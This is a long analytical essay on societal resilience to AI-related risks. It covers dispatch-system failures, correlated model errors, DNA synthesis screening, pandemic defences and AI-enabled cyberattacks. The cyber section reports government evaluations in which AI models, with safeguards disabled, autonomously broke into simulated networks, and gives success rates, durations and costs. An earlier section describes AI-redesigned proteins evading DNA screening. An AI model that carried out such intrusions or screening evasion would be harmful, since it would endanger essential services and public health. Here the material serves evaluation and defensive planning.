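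Monitoring is difficult partly because important signs can be faint. *The Systemic Potentials Management*, a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the example of an alarm light that is easy to notice alone but easy to miss when 22 others are already lit. Slow changes are also hard to see because people have usually forgotten one event by the time the next occurs weeks later. If an update made the dispatch AI slightly worse at understanding one regional accent, each dispatcher might correct a few errors without suspecting a wider problem, and the pattern would appear only if someone kept a record of the errors.

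Learning from rare events is even harder. According to Hollnagel, people learn when they have frequent opportunities to do so, when events resemble one another, and when they can confirm that they have learned something. A ten-day AI outage meets none of these conditions. He recommends also studying what goes right, since successes are far more common than accidents. The dispatch centre could review cases in which a dispatcher correctly overruled the AI, although such cases may reveal little about working without the AI for ten days.

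Hollnagel also argues that a resilient organisation must be safe, because fewer things go wrong when more things go right. This is true of the number of failures but not their severity, so an organisation could halve its failures and still do more damage if one of them were catastrophic.

### Graceful extensibility

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, the engineer David Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the capacity to stretch beyond those limits by finding new resources and changing priorities. Hospital emergency departments do this when they reorganise their work after a disaster with many casualties.

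Suppose the dispatch centre can handle 60 calls an hour without its AI. On an ordinary evening it receives 45, so a quarter of its capacity is free. If the AI fails during a storm and 90 calls arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. A brittle centre keeps answering calls in the order they arrive while a heart attack patient waits. An extensible one passes calls to a neighbouring centre, brings in off-duty staff and lets ambulance crews make more decisions themselves. It can do this only if it has already set up the telephone links and given crews that authority.

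Woods recommends measuring the risk of saturation by comparing remaining capacity with current and upcoming demands. This gives earlier warning than the resilience curve. At 59 calls an hour, the centre still provides full service, so the curve shows no loss, but the centre has almost no capacity left for an emergency.

He describes three ways a system loses the ability to stretch. It may respond too slowly and exhaust its capacity, as when dispatchers work double shifts on the first day and nobody is fit to work on the second. Groups may work at cross-purposes. For example, the dispatch centre might send every patient to the nearest hospital while that hospital is trying to divert them. People may also stick to an approach that no longer works, such as trusting the AI's urgency ratings after crews have reported that they are wrong.

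Practice helps. Woods gives the example of engineers who run large websites. They accept small failures, even at important times, because they learn which skills and tools they would need in a larger one. A dispatch centre has less freedom to do this, since someone could die if an ambulance is delayed. It could instead hide the AI's recommendations from dispatchers for an hour while a supervisor still sees them and steps in when necessary.

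In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods warns that managers often react to a surprise by demanding stricter compliance with the plan, which makes staff less willing to use their own judgement when the plan fails. He accepts that unguided initiative causes problems too, because teams may act in conflicting ways. How much freedom staff should have therefore depends on how unusual the situation is, which is difficult to write into a rule.

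Woods also argues that as systems grow larger and more interconnected, they perform better on average but a larger proportion of their failures are collapses. He gives no figures. If he is right, planners could become more confident as average performance improves, while the tail of possible losses gets heavier.

### Can safeguards eliminate accidents?

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had been signaled to close, and operators assumed it had closed. They concluded from other readings that the reactor contained too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

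In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow classifies systems by two properties. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see. Coupling is tight when one step quickly leads to the next and leaves little time or room to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts much else. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, or "normal". Jackson applies this theory to AI agents.

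In his view, adding warnings and safeguards does not solve the problem, because they make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Managers also face conflicting demands, because tight coupling requires fast, standard responses under central control, while complexity requires people on the spot to investigate and improvise.

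Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which had good safety records despite dangerous work. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on these "high-reliability organisations", attributes their success partly to a culture in which everyone watches for what they may be missing. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 paper *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* disputes the management dilemma in particular. Authority in these organisations can shift down the ranks when needed. A carrier runs on strict hierarchy most of the time, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing if they see something wrong on the deck.

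The reply shows that good organisation can keep a dangerous system running safely for a long time. About 100 US reactors operated for decades after Three Mile Island without another meltdown. The reply is weaker evidence about which habits kept these systems safe, because the researchers began with organisations that had not failed. Similar organisations with the same habits may have had accidents.

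In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with the organisations behind Three Mile Island, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that a company can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. The 737 MAX shows how a new automatic function can create a new danger. Boeing added software to make the plane handle like earlier models, but the software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes. These three cases don't show how often organisations with the same weaknesses avoid disaster.

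Neither theory settles the matter for a particular use of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone applying Perrow's theory has to identify the interactions that matter in that deployment. At the dispatch centre, a planner would look for feedback loops between the dispatch AI and hospitals' bed-management software. If the AI sends one hospital so many patients that it closes to new ones, the AI may then overload the next hospital.

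The planner would also check how tightly the steps are coupled. *The Missing Variable* (2025) gives the example of an AI alert that directly triggers an operator's action in a control room. A dispatcher who must approve the AI's choice adds some slack, but very little if they approve everything automatically. A longer check would catch more errors but would also delay every ambulance, including those the AI sent correctly.

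### Backups that fail together

The usual way to protect a service is redundancy, or having more than one means of providing it. If two backups each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. With a third such backup, all three fail 0.1% of the time.

A common-cause failure disables several backups at once, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities no longer gives the chance that they all fail. Suppose two backups each have a 0.1 chance of failing, and a share β of each one's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then roughly 0.1β + (0.1(1 − β))².

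| Share of failures with a common cause | Two backups both fail | Three backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even a small chance that a single event will disable every backup removes most of the benefit of adding a third. A planner who already has two backups can often do better by making them more different from each other than by buying another. In 2011 the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan left only one of 13 emergency diesel generators working. That generator stood in a separate building and was cooled by air rather than seawater.

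Organisations that rely on the same AI model share a common cause of failure. Suppose 20 dispatch centres each have a 5% chance of losing their AI in a given year. If the causes are independent, about one centre fails each year on average, and its neighbours can take its calls. If all 20 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, each centre still loses its AI about once every 20 years, so a regulator who looked only at each centre's reliability would see no difference. But all the centres would fail on the same day, and none could help another.

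The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 caused a failure of this kind, though not through an AI model. It disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications at the same time. Early press estimates put the damage to Australian businesses at more than A$1 billion.

Buying from different suppliers helps less if their products run on the same model, and different models may also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

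Correlated errors are a problem for designs that use several AI agents to check one another. If five agents are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always err together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) presents a system in which agents decide by consensus, and treats this as the high-reliability principle of deferring to expertise. The comparison is doubtful, because on an aircraft carrier authority moves to the person who knows most about the problem, and that person may disagree with everyone else.

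A fallback that uses no AI is the most independent backup the dispatch centre could have. It still shares some causes of failure with the AI, since a power cut could disable the telephones too. Staff also get worse at using it without practice.

### Measuring a whole country's capacity

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to assess how well a country could withstand AI-related risks. They want AI developers to consider where people will use a model as well as what it can do. A developer might, for example, set stricter safeguards against cyber misuse where defences are weak.

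The framework has three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce or adjust to risks over the longer term, such as training more security specialists.

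Assessors cannot observe these capacities directly, so they use indicators. They first work out how a hazard would lead to harm and which capacities would affect the result, then find a measurable proxy for each capacity. Gandhi and colleagues tried this for Australia, using public data on two hazards.

| Category | Chemical or biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against a rich-country average of 4.6 | 30.5% of businesses with 10 or more staff had incidents, against an average of 19.5% |
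| Coping capacity | Two of six Queensland hospitals had trained for such an attack in the past year | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site |
| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA | 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

Some of these indicators are much better than others. The number of hospital beds directly limits how many patients a country can treat. The number of GitHub users is a poor guide to how many people could repair a hospital network, since most software developers do not work in security.

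Indicators can also conflict. An international cybersecurity index places Australia in its top tier, although only 15% of its government bodies met the required practices. Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score and had no baseline for judging whether Australia's results were good enough. They conclude only that Australia may be able to improve in areas such as medical stockpiles, DNA screening and government cybersecurity.

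Nobody has validated the framework by checking whether countries with better indicators suffer less from AI-enabled harm. The authors call their choice of indicators "indicative only". They left out loss of control because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. The prototype also has no indicator for how many essential services depend on one supplier, although the paper discusses the CrowdStrike outage.

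One of its main sources, the Global Health Security Index, shows why validation matters. In 2019 it ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then had many Covid-19 deaths. A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for age and under-reported deaths and found that countries with higher scores generally did better. The index may therefore be a useful guide across countries but still badly mislead a government about its own preparedness.

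### What the measurements miss

A capacity can look adequate until it is needed. Hollnagel now calls his four abilities "potentials" (*How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials*, 2020), and he acknowledges in *RAG*, a book chapter on his assessment method, that an organisation may not realise its potential when it needs to. Past reliability is only a partial guide because relying on it means assuming that the future will resemble the past, as Woods points out in an interview with Increment (*Dr. David D. Woods*).

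Testing reduces uncertainty about a backup's reliability slowly. If the dispatch centre tests its backup every month for two years and it works all 24 times, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. The tests also give little evidence of how the backup would perform on a day when the AI, the telephones and the neighbouring centre all fail.

Averages can hide who bears the loss. If service across the region falls to 85% of normal, 90% of residents could have service at 90% while a remote district with the other 10% has service at 40%. Planners can plot a separate curve for each district, and for groups such as people who do not speak the main language. Otherwise they may direct repairs to wherever the work raises the average fastest, which is usually not where people are worst off.

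A return to 100% also counts as full recovery on the resilience curve, even if the original weakness remains. Suppose the dispatch centre reinstalls the same AI within 10 days, losing 300 percentage-point-days, and it fails again every two years. Five failures in a decade would bring the loss to 1,500. If the centre instead took 20 days to add a different system as a backup, it would lose 600 in the first failure, which looks twice as bad if only that outage is measured. But its total loss over the decade would be only 900, even if a second failure added another 300.

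## Preparing for an AI-enabled epidemic

An epidemic does more harm each day than the day before, because infected people infect others. The timing of the response therefore matters much more than it does for a broken dispatch system, which does roughly the same harm every day until someone repairs it.

Suppose cases in an outbreak double every five days. If health officials detect it 20 days earlier, they face one sixteenth as many cases, because they start four doublings earlier. A city that could trace the contacts of 100 patients might be unable to do so for 1,600.

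This model is unreliable early and late in an epidemic. When there are only a few cases, luck matters more than the average number of people each case infects, because many infect nobody and a few infect dozens. Later, growth slows as people stay at home or become immune. The model also doesn't predict the final toll. If the response only slows the spread, the epidemic may reach much the same size a few months later.

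The UK Covid-19 inquiry's second report, in 2025, cited modelling which found that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Cases were doubling every three to four days, so a simple formula based only on that doubling time would have predicted a cut of 70% to 80%. The 48% estimate comes from a model that allows for people having already changed their behaviour.

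The defences below take effect outside the AI model. They matter partly because developers are unsure how dangerous their own models are. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and a physical organism.

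Many DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, who heads one of them, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A competitor that skips it may win the order. That explains why suppliers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking for legal requirements, in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

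Database matching works best when a threat resembles something already known. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested what happens when a threat does not. The researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, then ran more than 75,000 of the resulting variants through four screening systems. According to heise online's *Study*, the systems reliably recognised the original proteins but not the redesigned ones.

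The researchers then worked with the software's makers on fixes that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals. Press reports at the time put average detection of these variants at about 97%. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the makers shipped the fixes before the paper appeared. This is a good model for disclosing a weakness, but it depends on someone also paying for the next fix.

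The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody made the variants to test whether they were harmful. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig told heise online that producing dangerous proteins still takes a lot of expertise. The study therefore shows that the software had a gap, but provides much less evidence about how many people could have used it.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027.

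To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code) with software that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

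The previous rules also tied screening to research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows, but they relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. The larger change in 2026 is that NIST will test the screeners and try to get past their screening. This testing is the strongest part of the policy, but also the least certain, because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

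The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it affects a would-be attacker without a federal grant only if their supplier chooses to screen all customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back these existing machines but does not require it.

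Congress could extend the rules to the whole American market. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by all gene synthesis providers. The House has its own bill. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

Other countries' rules matter because synthetic DNA can be shipped across borders. About 34% of the world's synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening and reporting duties for high-risk products and benchtop equipment (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). The Act was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its text, published by the Council of the EU, describes existing national rules as "divergent or absent". Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic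 acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is hopeful that foreign suppliers will adopt American standards to keep American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for small firms that sell only in their own country.

Some providers would still miss dangerous orders even if screening met its 2030 targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out these targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of this work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the providers that screen, about 28% of all providers would fail to catch a dangerous order. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. It now considers screening of gene-length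 orders insufficient on its own, and says it would fund other work if screening became much less robust.

### Finding an outbreak nobody is looking for

Most disease surveillance looks for known threats. A negative influenza test, for example, doesn't show what the patient does have. Untargeted (or metagenomic) sequencing instead reads a sample of all the genetic material present, and software sorts the fragments by organism. It can detect a virus that nobody thought to test for, as long as the virus makes up enough of the sample.

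Hospitals can apply this to swabs from patients. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Tan, Servellita and colleagues tested such a method for respiratory viruses at the University of California, San Francisco. It returned results in 14 to 24 hours, with a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 93.8% compared with standard tests. To imitate an unknown virus, the team deleted every human virus from the software's reference database. The software still recognised all 70 viruses they tried by their similarity to animal and plant viruses. That last test was a computer exercise, and a virus with no known relatives would be harder to find.

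Sharma and colleagues modelled a national network of this kind for the United States, called Threat Net, and estimated that it would cost $400 million to $800 million a year. They estimated a 95% chance that it would detect a new virus similar to the one that causes Covid-19 by the time ten infected people had visited emergency departments and 79 people had been infected nationwide. An outbreak that began with one person and doubled every five days would reach 79 infections in about a month.

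Wastewater testing can detect infections among people who never see a doctor. A single sample can cover a whole city, and many utilities already test for particular viruses. Untargeted sequencing is much harder because human viruses make up a tiny share of what wastewater contains.

Grimm and colleagues (2025) estimated that share in a modelling study in *The Lancet Microbe*, which combined sequencing data from four earlier projects with local infection rates. When 1% of the population caught the Covid-19 virus in a week, between 0.38 and 240 of every billion fragments came from it, depending on the project. With the best samples, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments each week and needs ten from the virus to raise an alarm would detect an outbreak in a city of a million people at about 400 new infections a week. With the worst samples, it would not detect the outbreak until about a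 quarter of the city was catching the virus each week, by which time hospitals would already have noticed it.

At an assumed $2,000 per billion fragments, weekly sequencing would cost about $100,000 a year per site, before staff and transport. The 600-fold gap between projects equals more than nine doublings, or over six weeks of warning, so finding out why some samples are so much better is probably a better use of money than sequencing more of the bad ones.

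Grimm and colleagues found that using a chemical panel to concentrate respiratory viruses before sequencing cut the yearly cost of a given sensitivity by a factor of 24 to 29. However, a panel captures viruses similar to those it was designed for, so it may miss unfamiliar ones that sequencing everything could detect.

Delay matters as much as sensitivity. If collecting, shipping, sequencing and analysing the samples takes ten days, cases will have quadrupled by the time officials are alerted. They then need to confirm the result and find the infected people, but a sewer sample can't show who is infected. Clinical and wastewater sequencing are therefore better used together.

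### Respirators, filters and ultraviolet light

Masks and clean air work against an airborne virus before anyone has identified it, which no vaccine can do. Three options are already on sale. A reusable respirator is a rubber or silicone mask that seals against the face and has replaceable filters. Portable air filters draw room air through a fine mesh. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria floating in the air. It comes either from lamps that shine across the upper part of a room or from far-UVC lamps, which can shine on people because their shorter wavelength barely penetrates skin.

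The prices in this table are approximate retail prices.

| Measure | In the laboratory | In real buildings | Readiness | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirator | Filters remove at least 95% of test particles, and the best ones 99.97% | No large trial has measured infections | Ready, but users need a fit test | $20–50 per person |
| Portable filter | Removes more than 99% of particles that pass through it | Removed virus from hospital air; effect on infections uncertain | Ready, but noise leads people to turn it off | $150–500 per room |
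| Germicidal ultraviolet | Far-UVC cut airborne bacteria by 98% in a test chamber | Strong effect in a tuberculosis ward; weak in care homes | Upper-room lamps are long established; far-UVC is newer | $500–3,000 per fixture |

All three look much better in the laboratory than in the field. The largest American trial of disposable N95 respirators (Radonovich et al., 2019) followed 2,862 health workers over four influenza seasons. Confirmed influenza occurred in 8.2% of worker-seasons with N95s and 7.2% with ordinary medical masks, a difference that chance could explain. The workers wore their masks or respirators only near patients and could catch influenza elsewhere. The trial is good evidence against expecting much from part-time use, but it didn't test all-day use in a severe epidemic.

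Reusable respirators have a clearer advantage in supply. A hospital network in Pennsylvania that switched to them in 2020 reported needing about 95% fewer disposable ones. A reusable respirator can last for years, so a hospital that owns enough does not depend on a factory in the first month of an epidemic, when other hospitals are also placing orders.

Researchers at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge tested air filters on a Covid-19 ward. They found the virus in the air on all five sampling days before they switched the filters on, on none of the five days while the filters ran, and on four of the five days after they switched them off. A later trial among 135 residents of Australian care homes found fewer respiratory infections with filters in bedrooms, but the main result was not statistically significant.

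The best field evidence for ultraviolet light comes from animals. In Lima, Escombe and colleagues piped air from a hospital ward to guinea pigs, and 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis when the ward's upper-room lamps were off, compared with 9.5% when they were on. But when Australian researchers put germicidal lamps in the shared areas of care homes, residents had only about 9% fewer respiratory infections, with a plausible range from 23% fewer to 9% more.

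A germicidal lamp or air filter protects only people in the room with it. Suppose 40% of infections happen in rooms with this equipment, and it prevents 80% of those. Total transmission falls by 32%. If each infected person would otherwise have infected 1.5 others, that number drops to about 1.02 and the outbreak almost stops growing. If they would have infected three, it drops only to about two, and cases still climb quickly. Clean air is therefore most useful in combination with other measures, and in the places where people spend the most time together.

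Portable filters are a safer purchase today than far-UVC lamps, which need more evidence before governments buy them on a large scale. The lamps produce a little ozone, which can react with other chemicals in the air, and researchers know less about years of exposure than about the short periods they have tested. Ventilation or a filter can remove some of the ozone.

### A vaccine within 100 days

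In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, leads much of the work. In 2020 regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

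Moderna's vaccine, authorised slightly later in the United States, shows where the time went.

| Step | Days after the sequence became public |
|---|---|
| Design finished | 2 |
| First volunteer injected | 65 |
| Large trial began | 198 |
| First result on protection | 310 |
| US emergency authorisation | 342 |

An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Design was already that fast because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and knew which protein to target. AI could save far more time with a virus from a poorly studied family. Researchers can also use AI before any outbreak to design candidate vaccines for each major virus family, then test them in small trials.

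AI may also shorten some of the work between the steps, such as choosing trial sites, analysing data and preparing documents for regulators. Its contribution to manufacturing is less clear. Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated lab that tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures. The cost of ingredients for a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram. This is encouraging for process development, but people still had to keep the lab running, and production would still require a factory and sterile vials.

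Trials are harder to shorten because immunity takes time to develop. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and counted infections from two weeks after the second, so 42 days passed before a volunteer's data counted toward the main result. Moderna then had to wait for enough participants to fall ill, which takes longer if other measures keep the epidemic small.

Regulators would therefore have to authorise a 100-day vaccine on less evidence than usual. They would rely on immune responses, safety data from similar vaccines, and close monitoring of the first recipients. This is reasonable in a deadly epidemic if people understand the trade-off. Even normal trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one person in 100,000, there is an 86% chance that no case will occur among 15,000 vaccinated trial volunteers.

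Delivery was the slowest part of the Covid-19 vaccine response. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Barnsley and colleagues estimated that a vaccine within 100 days would have averted another 8.3 million deaths, and that also investing in manufacturing and health systems would have raised the figure to 11 million.

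An epidemic can still grow enormously in 100 days. If infections doubled every five days, there would be 20 doublings, and 100 infections would become about 100 million, or fewer if too few people were left to infect. If masks, clean air and distancing stretched the doubling time to 20 days, 100 infections would become only 3,200. The 100-day vaccine goal therefore depends on these cruder defences slowing the spread first. Antibody treatments may arrive somewhat sooner, but they are expensive and hard to supply to whole populations.

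### Keeping essential workers at work

An epidemic can kill people it never infects if too few staff remain to run hospitals, water plants and power stations. Suppose a water plant has 20 qualified operators and needs at least 12 on a given day. If each has a 40% chance of being absent, the plant is short-staffed on about 40% of days. If protection halves that chance to 20%, it is short-staffed on about 1% of days. This calculation assumes that absences are independent, but in practice operators infect one another, so employers also need to keep shifts apart. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator went further and housed more than 30 staff at its control centres for weeks.

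Fear, like illness, can keep large numbers of people from work. When Balicer and colleagues surveyed public health workers in Maryland in the mid-2000s, nearly half said they would probably not report for duty during an influenza pandemic. Such surveys may overstate the problem, since most health workers did report for duty during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. But many more could stay away if a disease were much deadlier, particularly if their employers could not protect them.

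Reusable respirators are a cheap way to help protect essential workers. Supplying 20 million workers at $40 each would cost $800 million, or $80 million a year if the respirators last ten years, plus filters, fit tests and storage. Employers would have to hand them out in advance or store them nearby, because shipping them from a national warehouse would add days of delay. Employers will still lose staff unless workers also have paid sick leave, childcare if schools close, and colleagues trained to cover for them.

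### If the attack never comes

Critics can argue that these measures are a poor use of money when nobody has ever caused such an epidemic and estimates of the yearly risk are around 1% or lower. The usual answer is that most of the measures also work against natural epidemics, which will certainly come.

The economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimated in 2022 that spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine production capacity would bring a net gain of more than $400 billion. They assumed that pandemics would continue at about their historical rate, that developers would succeed in making a vaccine, and that the extra capacity could supply 70% of the world's population within six months.

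As a rough calculation for a broader package, suppose the world spends $10 billion a year on detection, respirators, cleaner air and vaccine readiness. The study of past epidemics by Marani and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 at about 2% a year. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the expected toll is about 300,000 deaths a year. If the package prevents a tenth of these, it saves 30,000 lives a year. At $1 million per life, well below the American figure because most victims would live in poorer countries, the benefit is $30 billion a year. The package would break even if it prevented only 3.3% of the deaths.

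The 10% is a guess, and the weak field results for clean air are a reason to doubt it. But the estimate leaves out lost schooling, economic damage, and the ordinary winter infections that filters might prevent.

Deliberate epidemics add little to the case for the package. In Righetti's model, attacks cause about 14,000 expected deaths a year if AI helps attackers effectively. Preventing a tenth of those deaths is worth $1.4 billion on the same assumptions, less than 5% of the total. Without natural epidemics, the critics would have a strong argument, because the package would pay for itself only if attacks were expected to kill 100,000 people a year. That figure is within Righetti's range but far above his central estimate.

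Unlike the other measures, DNA screening does almost nothing about natural epidemics, so its value depends on the attacks and laboratory accidents it prevents. If it prevented a tenth of the deaths in Righetti's AI scenario, it would be worth funding as long as it cost less than $1.4 billion a year worldwide, including the cost of delays to legitimate research.

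## Preparing for an AI-enabled cyberattack on essential services

Destructive software can spread through a country in an afternoon, while a new biological virus takes weeks. The people who run water plants, power grids and hospitals therefore have little time to decide what to do, and AI will probably shorten that time further.

### What AI changes for planners

Skilled intruders are scarce, which limits how many organisations they can attack at once. If AI systems can do most of the work, one group can attack hundreds of organisations in a night for little money. AI also shortens the time defenders have to repair a flaw after someone finds it and before someone exploits it.

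AISI tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks by letting them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours.

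That network was small and weakly defended. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder one, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

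The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that speed, an intrusion that began at 6 p.m. would typically be over by 9:30 the next morning, before many managers had heard about it. A thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and if only 5% of them worked against real networks (an invented figure), each break-in would cost about $3,400 in computing.

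Plans also go out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, as of February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. The next two models exceeded both trends. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, models can complete tasks about six times as long by a plan's next annual review. AISI does not claim that the trend will continue.

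### What the simulated networks lack

Zero Energy's computers ran automatic protection software, but it had no security team to notice an alarm and respond while the models attacked. Fifteen hours is long enough for a good team to catch an intruder, so the lack of a security team is probably the most important difference between Zero Energy and a well-defended company.

Other differences helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now use.

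Some differences made the test harder than real life. Zero Energy had no forgotten old machines and no employees who might make mistakes. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the network may be more secure than many working ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He thinks the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks unaided, but that the result does not prove they could reliably break into any hardened network.

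An attacker who breaks into a company's computers may still be unable to stop its service. Water and power companies run pumps and switches with operational technology (computers that control physical equipment), and many keep it partly separate from the office network. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a network that includes operational technology in 3 of 10 attempts, but that network had no active defenders either.

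The disabled safeguards will soon matter less. AISI estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, and Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra during 2027. A utility that needs a year to train its staff should therefore plan for attackers who already have such a model.

Attackers are already using AI, though with less dramatic results. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Switzerland confirmed five attacks driven by AI agents, according to a second-hand account in BagheeraAltered's *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack* (2026). Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and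 two of those got in, but none caused major disruption.

The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply. This is mildly encouraging because utilities already know how to fix most of these weaknesses.

### Responding before anyone knows the cause

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world for about 24 hours. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide because controllers were receiving unreliable data. Many people suspected an attack.

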